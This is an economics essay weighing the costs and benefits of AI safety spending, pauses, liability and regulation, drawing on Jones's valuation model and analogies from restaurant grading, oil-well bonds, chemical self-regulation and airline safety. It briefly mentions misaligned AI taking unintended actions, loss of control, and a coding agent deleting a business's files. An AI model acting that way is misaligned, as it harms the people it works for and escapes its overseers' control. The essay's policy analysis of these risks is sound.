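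American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. The figure reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, applies this figure to the chance that AI kills everyone. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. That is more than annual American GDP per head, about $85,000, but it is a single payment to protect all the years a person has left. If the danger falls within the next two decades, people could spread the payment over those years at a little over 5% of GDP a year. That is the most they should pay to remove the whole risk, and a programme that removed half of it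 would be worth half as much.

Jones compares AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. He infers that similar spending on AI could be justified, but concedes that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount for Covid. The comparison is also of little help in judging how effective the spending would be. People who stayed at home were less likely to catch the virus, but nobody knows how much AI risk a given sum would remove.

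The $10 million figure covers only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, even without counting people who might live in the future.

### How much risk the money removes

To get from the value of safety to a budget, Jones needs a formula for what spending achieves. His main case assumes a 1% risk, of which money can remove at most half. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part:

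remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^G

where G is total spending, measured in years of GDP. One year's GDP therefore lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would leave a risk of 0.67%. He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was zero in about a third of the runs and at least 1% in 65% of them. The latest version of the paper, a chapter in the book *The Economics of Transformative AI*, still concludes that at least 1% a year is justified in most scenarios. Gilson (2026) puts that at more than $310 billion a year.

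These recommendations look too high on the paper's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. That spending would reduce the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person if each life is valued at $10 million. The recommendations are probably too high because the model compares the benefit of ten years' spending with only one year's lost consumption. The table shows the recommended spending under the same equations when the cost is counted in all ten years.

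| Risk if nobody spends anything | Best yearly spending, counting one year's cost | Best yearly spending, counting all ten years' cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

With that change, the model's optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP for a risk of 10% rather than 1%, and zero for a risk below about 2.4%. People who accept the surveyed researchers' median estimates can still defend enormous budgets, but a 1% risk does not justify them unless spending reduces risk more effectively than Jones assumes in his main case.

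It might, because that assumption does not come from data, and the first few billion dollars could do far more good per dollar than the average. Valuing each of about 340 million American lives at $10 million puts the loss from their extinction at $3,400 trillion. (The earlier assessment of Stuart Russell's safety target used $100 trillion.) Under the formula, the first $10 billion removes about one chance in 900,000 of that loss, which is worth only $3.8 billion. If it instead removed one chance in 10,000, a hundredth of a 1% risk, it would be worth $340 billion.

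In slides from August 2025, Jones says that spending a third of 1% of GDP, about $100 billion, is straightforward to justify. The spending would be worth its cost if it averted a 1-in-34,000 chance of extinction. Whether it would do so depends on what the money buys, so costs and benefits have to be compared for particular precautions.

### Cheap precautions and costly ones

Reliable figures for the cost of testing, audits, security and compliance with AI laws are scarce, partly because developers rarely publish what they spend. OpenAI reported one of the few, saying that its new monitoring after the Hugging Face breach added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

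Rules can also discourage useful inventions. The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites a finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. Not every lost patent would have been beneficial, and AI developers may respond differently, but a cost estimate that counted only auditors' fees would leave out any useful inventions lost.

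When the benefit of a precaution is unknown, it helps to calculate how large the benefit would have to be to cover the cost. The costs below are assumptions. The cost of monitoring is 20% of a $10 billion computing bill, and the cost of waiting is based on new frontier models adding 1% to American GDP of $31 trillion.

| Precaution | Assumed cost | Cut in the chance of a $1 trillion disaster that would justify it | Cut in the chance of extinction that would justify it |
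|---|---|---|---|
| A human uplift trial | $10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 340 million |
| A year of closer monitoring | $2 billion | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| A two-month wait for every frontier developer | $50 billion | 1 in 20 | 1 in 68,000 |

Someone who thinks extinction is impossible could still favour an uplift trial, which tests whether a model helps people carry out a dangerous task. Even a slight chance of preventing a large disaster would be enough to justify the trial, but it only helps if the developer acts on an alarming result.

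The case for the monitoring depends more on one's view of the risk. It would cost more than twice the $893 million of AI-enabled fraud that the FBI recorded in 2025, so preventing all of that fraud would not be enough to justify it. The monitoring would also have to make large cyberattacks or a loss of control less likely. The two-month wait is hard to justify unless the risk of catastrophe is substantial.

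Some precautions cost the developer little but make the product less useful. Suppose a stricter filter blocks some harmless requests, and 100 million users each lose 10 cents' worth of help a month. Together they would lose $120 million a year, more than the $89 million that victims would save if the filter prevented a tenth of the recorded fraud. The filter could therefore fail a cost-benefit test even if it were free to run.

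Skipping a cheap precaution is therefore a stronger sign of market failure than declining to delay a launch. Most developers do not run uplift trials or get independent reviews of their safety tests. Neither has to delay a launch if the work starts early enough, and both cost little compared with what the leading developers spend on computing. The direct expense is unlikely to explain why developers skip them.

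Developers may have other reasons for skipping a precaution. A review can expose trade secrets, and a review that changes no decisions wastes money even if it is inexpensive. Giving a board the power to stop a release costs almost nothing unless the board uses it, in which case the developer may lose a whole launch. Developers may also have misjudged the risk, as OpenAI perhaps did before the breach.

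### What delay costs

People lose a lot by waiting if AI will soon bring large benefits. In earlier work, Jones asked what one-time risk of extinction people should accept for AI that raised economic growth to 10% a year. If each doubling of income is worth the same to them, they should accept a risk of up to 33%. If extra income matters much less to people who are already well off, the limit falls to 2% or below. But it rises to about 25% if AI would also halve death rates, because people would then be accepting one risk of death to reduce another.

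The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a similar case for AI far beyond human ability. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Considering only people alive now, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. A summary on LessWrong, *nick bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, notes that he assumes a life without ageing would last about 1,400 years, which makes every year of delay a large loss.

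Even so, Bostrom argues in his abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), that the best strategy is often to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. The pause would leave time for testing.

The AI Futures Project, by contrast, wants to delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If a ten-year delay postponed a technology that would halve the roughly 3 million American deaths a year, about 15 million more Americans would die, or 4.4% of the population. To save as many lives as it lost, the delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by at least 4.4 percentage points. It could therefore be acceptable to somebody who puts that risk at 20%, but not to somebody who puts it at 1%.

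### The case for gradual adoption

Delay also gives people time to learn how dangerous a technology is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, in which case some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. Each year that passes without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one, so the question is how long each sector should wait before switching.

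A sector should switch once the extra output it would gain now exceeds

μ × λ × η × (the loss from being stuck with the new technology after a disaster)

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which disaster strikes if it is, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is 50%, so their product starts at 0.5% a year. The damage in a sector is one to five times its output, and the old technology improves by 2% a year.

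| Yearly growth of the new technology | Sectors using it after 20 years | After 40 years | Time to full adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 3% | 78% | About 40 years |
| 3.8% | 5% | 30% | Almost 60 years |

The faster a technology improves, the more slowly it should spread. The damage from misuse grows with the technology's power, and because its benefits lie mostly in the future, a short delay loses only a small part of them. But if the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt more of it.

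Adoption is slow in the example partly because the new technology is at first no better than the old, so early adopters gain nothing. Some businesses, however, already benefit a great deal from AI. The model also takes the danger as given. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that faster adoption can be best if regulation or something else prevents misuse, so good safeguards can make it reasonable to adopt AI faster.

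Unregulated firms in the model adopt the technology too early because they consider only the damage they bear themselves. The sectors that should adopt it last may also adopt it first. For example, spreading disinformation could be profitable for a social media company but disastrous for democracy. A tax set separately for each sector would correct both problems, but it requires a lot of information. A simpler rule would bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until the risk looked low enough.

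### When waiting teaches nothing

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the danger as time passes, even if nobody uses the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and argues that many harms appear only once a technology is in use. A laboratory test can't show how students will behave after years with a chatbot, or how a new algorithm will affect public debate.

Suppose a product brings benefits of 1 in each of two periods, but does damage of 4 in each period if it is harmful. Over a single period, releasing it is worthwhile if the chance that it is harmful is below 25%. At 35%, the first period brings an expected loss of 0.4. But the developer then learns whether the product is harmful, and withdraws it if it is. There is a 65% chance that it is safe and brings another 1 in the second period. The expected total gain is therefore 0.25, so release is worthwhile despite the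 expected loss in the first period. With these numbers, release is worthwhile up to a risk of 40%.

At a risk of 35%, a perfect laboratory test would do better, because waiting for the result and releasing the product only if it was safe would be worth 0.65. The argument for speed therefore depends on laboratory tests revealing little.

The value of stronger precautions also depends on whether the developer can withdraw the product. If it can't, the best choice in Gans's model is a partial release, which lets the developer learn about the product before releasing it more widely. At a 20% risk, the developer should start with about two-thirds of users, whereas it should release to everyone if it had no chance to learn. At a 27% risk, it should start with slightly under half of users, whereas without the chance to learn it should not release the product at all.

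Gradual release suits a chatbot that runs on the developer's own computers better than it suits an open-weight model. Nobody would be left to learn from human extinction, so the only useful evidence about that risk comes from laboratory tests, smaller accidents and near misses.

Learning from use also requires someone to notice the harm and report it. AI companies report very few of the incidents they are involved in. Incident reporting and access for outside researchers cost little, and both become more valuable if companies follow Gans's argument and release products early.

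### Those who expect less danger

Many people think the risk of an AI catastrophe is far below the estimates in such surveys. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not unreasonable". In *Secure What Is Already Here*, Lee (2026) responds that people who believed such numbers would be cashing in their retirement savings, and he sees nobody doing it. But a person who believed Hinton would still have a 90% chance of needing the money, so keeping it is sensible either way.

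A more serious argument is that acting on exaggerated fears does harm. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) expects AI to change the economy over decades, with people and organisations remaining in control. It argues that drastic measures meant to contain superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, with harms more like those of earlier technologies, such as inequality. It also calls on governments to reduce uncertainty about the risks, which is a reason to support cheap tests and disclosure even if one opposes a pause.

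In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take a position between those who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and those who want to protect existing institutions from change. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of human and organisational change will limit its effects. They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal, as they think it has in resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

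Kapoor and colleagues therefore want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, meaning better able to limit the damage when other defences fail. They consider resilience the most neglected defence, because capable AI will be widely available, including to people who want to misuse it. RAND (2026) also proposes making resilience the central goal of AI policy. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to it, according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026).

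Society's resilience to attacks can change whether a developer's precaution is worth taking. Suppose cyberattacks would cause $10 billion of expected harm, and a $3 billion safeguard would prevent half of it. The safeguard would be worth its cost because it would prevent $5 billion of harm. But if better-protected hospitals and power grids had already cut the expected harm to $4 billion, the same safeguard would prevent only $2 billion and would no longer be worth it. Critics who demand more from developers should therefore check whether somebody else could reduce the harm more cheaply. If the public pays for that protection, though, developers still don't bear the cost of the risk they create.

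But besides better outside defences, Kapoor and colleagues want investment in controlling, monitoring and securing AI systems so that misaligned ones can't take unintended actions. Much of that work falls to developers, so Kapoor and colleagues aren't arguing that developers already do enough. The work includes precautions that OpenAI strengthened only after the breach.

### How the verdict changes

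The table below compares three precautions under different assumptions. Each precaution's benefit is the chance of extinction, times the share of that chance it removes, times the value of American lives, which is $3,400 trillion. This leaves out smaller harms and people in other countries, and including either would favour precaution. The first precaution is the $2 billion of monitoring. The other two are two-month waits. One postpones modest economic gains, worth $50 billion, and the other postpones medical advances that would halve American deaths. Two months of those advances would save 250,000 lives, worth $2.5 trillion.

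| Chance of extinction | Share the precaution removes | Benefit | Monitoring ($2 billion) | Wait, modest gains lost ($50 billion) | Wait, medical gains lost ($2.5 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | $3.4 trillion | Worth it | Worth it | Worth it |
| 1% | 1% | $340 billion | Worth it | Worth it | Not worth it |
| 0.1% | 10% | $340 billion | Worth it | Worth it | Not worth it |
| 0.1% | 1% | $34 billion | Worth it | Not worth it | Not worth it |
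| 0.01% | 0.1% | $340 million | Not worth it | Not worth it | Not worth it |

The monitoring would be worthwhile even if the risk is only one in a thousand, provided it removes a hundredth of that risk. A two-month wait that removes the same fraction would not be worthwhile even if the risk is one in a hundred, if the wait really would postpone such large medical gains.

That last condition is doubtful. Kapoor and colleagues point out that new drugs need years of clinical trials. If trials are what limits medical progress, a model that arrives two months late may delay few cures, and the cost of waiting would be closer to $50 billion than to $2.5 trillion. Faster trials would bring cures sooner, but would also raise the cost of each month's delay in frontier models.

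## What happens to safety when incentives or rules change?

Whether closer monitoring or a pause is worth its cost depends on the size of the risk, and estimates of that risk differ a hundredfold. Economists can get some evidence without settling on an estimate by observing how firms respond when their incentives change. If firms were already taking an efficient level of care, stronger incentives should add cost and little safety, but if a market failure was keeping care too low, the harm prevented should outweigh the added cost.

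AI developers have faced few changes in incentives or rules, all of them recent. Restaurants, oil drilling and the chemical industry have had clearer changes, and swings in airline profits offer a looser test.

### Grade cards in restaurant windows

Los Angeles County inspected its restaurants for years without showing diners the results. In November 1997, a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary kitchens. From January 1998, inspectors gave each restaurant a card to put in its window, with an A for a score of 90 or more out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Some cities in the county soon required restaurants to display the card, while others left it optional for months. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998.

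Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene. Where display was compulsory, the cards raised revenue by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and lowered it by 1% at those with a C. For an average restaurant, an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year. Inspection scores rose by 5.3%, after allowing for changes in the scoring rules. They also rose by 3.9% where display was optional, though those restaurants may have expected it to become compulsory.

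Jin and Leslie also estimated that compulsory cards cut hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20%. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and food-related illnesses with other digestive disorders. On these figures, hygiene had been too low across thousands of competing restaurants, and it rose within months once diners could see it.

Some of the rise in scores came from more lenient inspectors. Scores bunched at exactly 90 after the cards appeared, which suggests that inspectors overlooked small violations to spare restaurants a B. Hospital figures were supposed to settle whether kitchens had become cleaner, but Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that the cards' effect on hospitalizations disappeared with better data and methods. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California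 before the cards appeared, and illness later fell similarly in nearby counties that had not changed their grading.

Even without the hospital result, the study shows that customers respond to safety information they can understand at a glance. It doesn't show that the extra hygiene was worth its cost, which Jin and Leslie did not measure. Even a 20% fall in admissions would have prevented only about 80 a year. If each of the county's roughly 22,000 restaurants had spent $1,000 more a year on hygiene, the cost would have been about $275,000 per admission avoided. Whether that was worthwhile would depend on how many milder illnesses the spending also prevented. The extra revenue at A-grade restaurants can't replace that calculation, because some of it may have come from their rivals.

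AI's closest equivalent to a grade card is a scorecard such as the AI Safety Index, which mostly grades documents. The Los Angeles cards depended on kitchen inspections. The Transparency Policy Project counts about 75,000 inspections in 2003, many unannounced. Leslie also warned that report cards would not work everywhere. In a 2005 Stanford Graduate School of Business article, he says that health insurers might change their behaviour to get the best grade even if the criteria were wrong. AI developers could do the same. A card would also do little for strangers, who don't choose the product.

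### Insurance for Texas oil producers

An oil producer that goes bankrupt can leave its wells unplugged, and they may then contaminate groundwater. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) studied a Texas law, passed in June 2001, that made it harder for producers to avoid paying for such damage. From March 2002, producers needed a bond or similar financial guarantee to renew their annual licences. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers set the price of these guarantees based on a producer's ability to pay for environmental damage and its safety record.

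The table gives the main results from the *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*. A blowout is an uncontrolled release of oil or gas from a well.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Wells abandoned per lease by producers leaving the industry | Down 65% |
| Violations of water-protection rules per lease | Down 25% |
| Blowouts per active drilling rig | Down 69% (51% when compared with Louisiana) |
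| Producers leaving the industry in a year | Up from about 10% to 16% while the rule took effect |
| Output of the smallest 80% of producers | Down about 5% |

The improvement came mainly from small producers, as the judgment-proof problem implies. Boomhower estimates that one abandoned well did about $119,900 of damage, more than a year's revenue for any producer in the smallest 40%. Water-rule violations fell noticeably among small drillers and hardly changed among large ones. Many of the drillers with the worst records left the market, and most of their production moved to larger firms with better records, so some of the improvement came from a change in who was drilling.

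This is also the best evidence from the four industries that added safety was worth its cost. Texas spent about $14,300 on average to plug and clean up an abandoned well, and the producer could usually have done it for less. An open well did about $111,000 of expected damage through groundwater contamination and methane. That figure depends heavily on a survey of what Texan households would pay to protect water wells, although house prices near gas wells in Pennsylvania imply a similar value. If clean water were worth only a tenth as much, the damage would be about $13,000, and plugging a well at the state's cost would roughly break even.

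The rule also drove out some producers that might have caused no damage. But Boomhower notes that the lost production was expensive and may have cost society more than it was worth.

Producers can still avoid cleanup costs by selling old wells. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, find that low-revenue American wells are especially likely to be sold to low-revenue companies. Sold wells then produce about as much as other wells, but their new owners are less likely to plug them. Cowan (2026), in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars*, puts the bill for abandoned wells in Texas at a record $202 million. Deeper wells and higher costs explain some of the increase, so it doesn't prove that the insurance rule failed, but the rule did not end the problem.

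When an accident is small enough for leading AI developers to pay for the damage, they are like the large Texas producers, and compulsory insurance might change little. They are more like the small producers when a catastrophe would cost more than they could pay, but insurers have no long record of AI catastrophes to base prices on. A developer could also leave its riskiest business to a thinly funded company that builds on its model, much as oil producers sold their old wells.

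### A chemical industry code without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but companies chose their own targets. One code required members to keep reducing waste, without specifying an amount. Members assessed their own progress, no outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

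King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied about 1,500 chemical firms between 1987 and 1996. They added up each plant's toxic emissions, giving more weight to more dangerous chemicals, and compared the total with the total expected for a plant of that size and type.

Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began, and they improved no faster than other firms afterwards. In some comparisons they improved more slowly. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so the members' figures alone could have made the code look effective. After 1990 non-members began improving faster, while members continued at about their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that membership may have protected poor performers from outside pressure by making them look like everyone else.

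We can't tell from this result whether the industry's customary care was efficient. The code barely changed what a company would lose by polluting, so we would expect it to achieve little under either explanation. The lesson for AI is that a company can adopt a detailed standard without changing much else.

Accidents are closer than emissions to what most people fear from AI. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that Responsible Care did reduce accidents at members' plants. This is compatible with the emissions result, because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops its production, while the people who live nearby bear most of the harm from routine emissions. A code that spreads good methods should work best where companies already have a reason to use them.

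The industry later made the programme stricter. Responding to the study in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a spokesman said that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had to follow a security programme with outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King says that voluntary programmes work better when members face pressure from activists or the threat of regulation, and when outsiders check what members do.

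AI safety frameworks look more like the original codes than the later version, since developers mostly set their own limits and check their own compliance. Chemical companies at least had to report emissions data to the government, so researchers could check the code against results.

### Airlines with less money

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) examined whether airlines had more accidents after less profitable years, using records of 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. The study adjusted for differences such as flight length and the harsh conditions in Alaska. A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher in one year was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents in the next. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that would be a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The link appeared mainly at the smaller of these airlines, with no clear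 effect at the largest.

An extra engine inspection prevents the same harm after a good year as after a bad one. If airlines decided how careful to be only by comparing the cost of precautions with the harm prevented, last year's profits should make little difference. But an airline close to bankruptcy has less to lose from a crash. It may also have trouble borrowing, which would make the inspection cost it more.

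Airline profits did not change at random, so something else could have affected both profits and safety. Bad managers, for example, might lose money and neglect maintenance. But the link between profits and safety was even stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own average, so permanent differences in management are an unlikely explanation. Rose did not try to determine whether airlines were too careful or not careful enough overall.

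BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes a later study that found a different pattern. Madsen studied 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 and found that they were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% by which an airline's performance differed from its profit goal, the chance of an accident fell by 7%. Airlines seem to have been less safe when the target was within reach, though Madsen does not think managers consciously cut safety to reach it.

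Rose's results suggest watching smaller AI developers that are short of money, while Madsen's suggest watching any developer close to a financial goal, such as a revenue target before a share sale. Neither study measures the effect of competition itself, since an airline can lose money because of fuel prices or a recession. AI developers also have more freedom to cut back on safety than the airlines did, because airlines had to meet detailed federal safety rules. Those rules may be why profits had no clear effect on accidents at the largest airlines.

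### Three deadlines for AI developers

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow on January 1, 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The European Union's AI Act rules for general-purpose models already applied, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, The Next Web reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

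The Future of Life Institute collected evidence for its index until June 3, 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect but before the other two dates. Companies often act before a deadline, and the restaurants that could have hidden their cards may have acted early too. The evidence could therefore already include some response to the later deadlines.

The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. Meta explains in more detail how it identifies risks and how those risks might lead to harm. But the institute said the frameworks had "weak teeth", citing the gaps in thresholds, audits and authority described earlier.

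The documents therefore changed more clearly than the practices. A law that requires a company to publish its framework but lets the company choose the threshold penalizes having no document and does little to penalize weak safeguards. We would expect such a law to produce fuller frameworks whether or not stronger safeguards are worth their cost.

Some practices may have changed too. The institute credits OpenAI with broader risk assessment and more varied outside testing, and says Meta now rewards people who find flaws related to catastrophic risks. However, it is unclear whether the new laws caused these improvements, because either company might have made them anyway.

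SB 53 can't explain why the five frameworks exist, because all five companies had published one by August 2025. At most it explains the revisions, which have other plausible causes too. The models had become more capable, so there were more dangers to cover. Business customers may have asked for more detail. The index may also have had an effect, since the institute tells each company how to raise its future score "with relatively modest effort". A company that follows such advice could be improving its safety or doing what Leslie feared health insurers would do.

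A comparison group would help to separate these explanations, as Louisiana did for the Texas insurance rule. Meta and xAI are roughly comparable because both are American companies that faced the approaching deadlines. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the index, Meta rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The deadlines alone can't explain such different results. But a company's rank also depends on how its competitors do and on the graders' judgement, so the change in rank is not a precise measure of either company's safety.

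Mistral's last place weakens the claim that an approaching deadline in a developer's home market is enough to make it publish a full framework. It does not show that European regulation has failed, because the AI Act covers companies that offer their models in the EU, wherever they are based, so American developers faced it too. The Commission also had no power to fine anyone under these rules when the institute gathered its evidence. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had not published a full framework either, though much of their business is in China.

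The clearest changes in practice came after June. OpenAI's first pause and its closer monitoring date from August 2026, the month the Commission's new powers under the AI Act began. Both changes also followed the Hugging Face breach, which came too close to the start of those powers for timing to show how much the threat of fines mattered.

New York's law may eventually allow a better test. It applies to developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so researchers could compare companies just above and just below that line. They would need to check whether a practice that takes money or time, such as an independent review before release, became more common only among the companies covered. Because so few developers are near the line, one unusual company could decide the result.

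### When severe accidents are rare

The older studies had far more data than anyone will soon have about AI. Boomhower had records of more than 10,000 oil producers, while the AI Safety Index covers nine developers. Rose studied only 35 airlines, but they had almost 1,000 accidents in 30 years. Even with that much data, the basic link between profits and accidents fell slightly short of statistical significance, though the comparisons within each airline were more precise.

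Suppose AI causes two severe accidents a year and a new rule cuts that to one. Researchers would need about 12 years of records from before the rule and 12 from after it to have a 50% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 95% confidence level. By then, AI models would have changed so much that the comparison would mean little. Researchers therefore might not be able to tell from accident records whether a rule had saved many lives or none.

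Near misses are more common than accidents, so they might reveal a change in safety sooner. In the 1980s, the airlines in Rose's study had about 87 reported incidents per million departures, compared with three accidents. At small airlines, each additional percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4–8% fewer incidents, a much clearer result than the accident data gave.

But incident counts also depend on who reports them. At the largest airlines, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents. International flights had almost no reported incidents, which Rose suspects was partly because American regulators were less likely to find out about incidents abroad. Since AI companies have reported so few incidents, a rise after New York's law takes effect would at first most likely mean better reporting. A developer with many reports may also be more careful than one with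 none.

Regular tests by outsiders would avoid some of this problem. Los Angeles could see restaurant scores change within about six months because inspectors kept visiting and checking the same things. An outside tester could try to get past each developer's safeguards every few months, without warning, and publish the results. Restaurant scores bunched at 90, which suggests keeping the tester from knowing how close a developer is to a better grade.

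## Does a market failure justify regulation, and of what kind?

Even if outside tests showed that developers skip precautions worth far more than they cost, a government that tried to correct this could leave people worse off. The economist Harold Demsetz made the general point in a 1969 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) quotes at length.

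Demsetz objected to comparing a real market with an ideal outcome and treating every shortfall as a reason for government to act. He called this the "nirvana approach" and wanted economists to compare real institutions with one another, since all are flawed. He was criticizing Kenneth Arrow, who had shown how a free market might produce too little innovation. According to Econlib's *Biography of Harold Demsetz*, Demsetz accepted that ideal intervention might help but said Arrow had not shown that actual intervention would.

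The errors that Demsetz expected from this approach can also arise in AI policy. Critics of developers commit what he called the "grass greener" fallacy if they assume that a new agency would judge risks better, and the "free lunch" fallacy if they ignore what its audits would cost. Expecting officials and executives to stop pursuing their own interests would be the "people could be different" fallacy.

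### How regulation can fail

Government failure occurs when an intervention leaves society worse off than the flawed market would have. It often starts with regulators lacking information. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, gives the example of a rule that requires safety audits only for models above a certain size. If new designs make smaller models just as dangerous, the rule misses them. By the time officials understand a system well enough to regulate it, developers may have moved on to another.

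Companies can also capture a regulator, steering it towards their own interests. Demsetz thought governments created more lasting monopolies than markets did. Econlib's *Harold Demsetz* gives two of his examples, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which restricted entry by new airlines, and the Federal Communications Commission, which held back cable television. An AI regulator would depend on a few companies for much of its technical information, and might hire from them too.

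Rules can protect large companies from competition even if nobody intends it. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 0.02% of revenue for a company with $100 billion in revenue and 20% for one with $100 million. New York's law avoids this by covering only developers with more than $500 million in revenue. But small developers may also be the ones with too few assets to pay for the harm they cause, which is an argument against exempting them.

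Developers may also move abroad. Suppose a strict rule halves the risk from each developer that stays and doubles the risk from each one that leaves. If the developers are otherwise alike, total risk falls when fewer than a third leave and rises when more do. The European Union limits this problem by applying its AI Act to any company that offers models there, wherever it is based. That protects Europeans from products sold in Europe, but not from an accident in a foreign laboratory.

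### Different remedies for different failures

If developers ignore harm to strangers because they don't pay for it, the most direct remedy is to make them pay. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) describes a 2025 Rhode Island bill that would have let non-users sue a developer if its AI did something that would be negligent or intentional wrongdoing in a human. The developer could have been liable even if it had taken considerable care. This kind of liability lets developers choose their precautions, so the government doesn't need to know which ones work.

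Disclosure and audits are better suited to cases where buyers can't judge safety, because they let a careful developer prove that it is careful and charge for it. But they do little to protect third parties, and AI Frontiers warns of a shortage of qualified independent auditors and of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork without improving safety much.

A race calls for common rules, or for permission to make agreements that competition law might otherwise forbid. Friedman thinks courts would probably accept genuine safety agreements among developers, but favors an explicit exemption to remove doubt. However, companies could use the same meetings to agree on prices or delay products that compete with their own. Choi and colleagues see a case for direct regulation partly because governments have few ways to reduce a first-mover advantage. If the race is a stag hunt,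 reliable inspections might be enough to stop everyone from rushing, but if it is a prisoner's dilemma, the rule also needs penalties.

Where nobody knows how to make a system safe, the government can pay for research without deciding how careful each company should be. But research money won't make a company use a costly method, so it can't replace liability or rules where developers already know what to do.

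### Choosing between liability and regulation

Shavell's 1984 paper *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* proposed four criteria for choosing between the two: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

Developers usually know more than officials about their own models, which favours liability over regulation. But officials may know more about dangers common to all developers, such as which terrorist groups are trying to make biological weapons. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) considers a similar case, in which the regulator knows about part of the risk that firms don't. Regulation can then correct for firms underestimating the risk.

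Large developers can pay for most ordinary harms but not for every catastrophe. Friedman cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of Covid-19 to the United States. Anthropic, with a market value of about $1.3 trillion, might be able to pay for damage on the scale of Katrina but not Covid-19. A developer's chance of escaping a lawsuit also depends partly on whether the victim can identify the model involved. A business knows whose coding agent deleted its files, but a fraud victim may never learn which model the criminal used.

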